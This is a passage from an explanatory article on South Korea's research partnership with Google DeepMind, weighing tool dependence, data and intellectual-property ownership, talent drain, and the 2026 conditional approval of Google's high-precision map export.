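Supporters of the partnership can answer that waiting for a Korean tool also loses research time. Suppose AI co-scientist saves a group of ten researchers 10% of their time, which is like having one extra researcher. If a Korean equivalent arrives in four years, a group that waits for it loses four years of one researcher's work. If the group uses Google's tool instead, and all ten need three months to adjust when Google withdraws it, they lose two and a half years of one researcher's work. With these invented numbers, the group gains overall if it has the tool for four years before losing it, but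 would have done better to wait if Google withdrew it after one year.

Much depends on how easily researchers can switch to other tools. They could make switching easier by keeping their data and tests in formats that other systems can read, and by occasionally running the same problem on a Korean or open-source tool. Replacing AlphaEvolve should be fairly easy because the user writes and keeps the evaluator. AI co-scientist would be harder to replace if a laboratory stopped forming its own hypotheses.

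The agreement probably adds little to South Korea's reliance on foreign companies for now. Many Korean biologists were already using AlphaFold, and the government relies much more on Nvidia for processors than on Google for science.

### Who would get the data and ideas?

A scientist who uses AI co-scientist has to describe the research goal and may add unpublished results. Even without raw data, that description can reveal what a laboratory thinks is promising. Google also learns where its tools fail, which helps it improve them.

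Neither side appears to have published terms on who owns the results of joint research, whether Google may train models on Korean data, or who may apply for patents. In its February paper, the ministry offers companies that join K-Moonshot a share of the intellectual property and first use of the results. A Korean company might reasonably want to know whether Google has a competing claim.

The argument for sharing is that unused data are worth little, and joint projects would give institutes a reason to clean and combine theirs. Korean scientists would also learn how Google's researchers prepare data and test models, which they couldn't learn from the finished software. Kim Yong-beom said in his briefing that he expected Korean capabilities in biotechnology, climate science and energy to "leap forward".

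Both arguments could be right, depending on the project. An institute gives away little by sharing public weather measurements, but a list of failed drug candidates could be worth a great deal to Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs. The institute should agree on ownership before uploading such a list.

### Would Google hire the best people?

Hassabis named South Korea's universities and researchers first when he explained the country's appeal. Kim said the campus would take on interns. An internship lets a company assess someone for several months before making a job offer.

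The number of people likely to leave for Google is small next to the 16,000 specialists at public institutes, but even a few departures can matter to a small team. Ryu praised Motif for achieving world-class results with a small research staff. If a few dozen people can build the country's highest-scoring model, losing five of them to Google would hurt the company.

Some researchers also return from abroad. Minkyung Baek worked on RoseTTAFold in the United States and is now a professor in Seoul, and the director of KAIST's laboratory with Nvidia came from Nvidia. A Korean student who spends six months at Google DeepMind may return with skills that no Korean laboratory could have taught. The ministry could show which effect is larger by publishing, in a few years, how many former interns work in South Korea.

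Support for Google and support for domestic AI overlap in Korea. Bae, who signed the memorandum, is also the most prominent advocate of a Korean frontier model. In September he wrote that the gap between countries with and without such capabilities would affect their economies and security as well as their technology. Financial News backed the partnership in its editorial on the day of the signing because it considered the country a latecomer.

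### Google's request for detailed maps

The dispute over Google Maps was an older and sharper version of the same argument about data. Google wanted to move a 1:5,000 government map of South Korea, on which one centimetre represents 50 metres, to its servers abroad. It had been using a 1:25,000 map, on which one centimetre represents 250 metres, and said it needed the more detailed map for navigation and walking directions.

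In 2007 and 2016, the South Korean government refused to let Google export high-precision map data because the data could expose military sites. Google applied again in February 2025. Officials postponed their decision three times, which they had never done before with a foreign company, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High-Precision Map Export Approved Under US Trade Pressure*. On 27 February 2026, a body of seven ministries and private advisers approved the request with conditions (The Korea Times, *Korea conditionally approves Google request to export map data*, 2026).

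The approval required Google to remove or restrict coordinates for South Korean territory, obscure sensitive sites in satellite and street images, and leave out contour lines. Google also had to provide a "red button" for security emergencies and station an officer for map affairs in the country. The government can suspend or revoke the approval if Google breaks these conditions, according to The Investor's *Approval mandates removal of coordinates and domestic processing, easing US tariff tension*.

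Google agreed to have the sensitive map data processed on the servers of a Korean partner, reportedly the navigation company TMAP Mobility, and to export only what it needed. It did not have to build a data centre in South Korea. On 13 November the government confirmed that Google had met the security requirements (The Korea Times, *Google complies with Korea's security requirements for high-precision map data*, 2026). The transfer will probably begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to 정's *20년 만에 지도 반출⋯구글, 韓 서비스 강화 추진* (2026).

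Opponents worried about both military bases and South Korea's mapping industry. Experts warned in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Experts doubt Google's blurring tactic can resolve Korea's security concerns* (2025) that the country could end up buying maps from Google if its own industry declined. Kim In-hyun, who runs a Korean mapping company, argues in a 2026 book that sovereign AI depends on control of maps and spatial data as well as on technology.

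Jeong Jin-do of Korea National University of Education estimated that eight industries would lose 150 to 197 trillion won over ten years. That averages at least 15 trillion won a year, or more than 0.5% of the country's GDP, which seems very high for a change in the scale of one company's maps. He presented the estimate at a forum of the mapping profession shortly before the government decided.

The map conditions would be a useful model for research data. Scientists could process sensitive records in South Korea and send Google only the results it needs, under terms that let the government stop the transfers. Stopping them would not, however, erase what the company had already learned from the data.

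### Was the map decision connected with Hassabis's visit?

Kim said the meeting with Hassabis was "completely unrelated" to the map issue and that Hassabis had come for the AlphaGo anniversary. The timing supports his account, since the government had approved the map export two months before the visit and Google didn't need to offer a research partnership to get it.

American trade policy also better explains the approval. The United States had complained that the map restrictions were a trade barrier and was threatening tariffs. The land ministry cited benefits for tourism and map-based services, but JURIST's *South Korea conditionally approves Google's high-precision map data export* reports that the official review covered trade as well as security.

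There are two reasons not to take "completely" literally. In April Google still had to satisfy the government that it had met the conditions, so it had an interest in good relations. It also sent its head of public policy to the meeting, whose job would normally include disputes like the one over maps. Neither fact shows that anyone discussed maps or traded one decision for the other, and no public document indicates such a trade.
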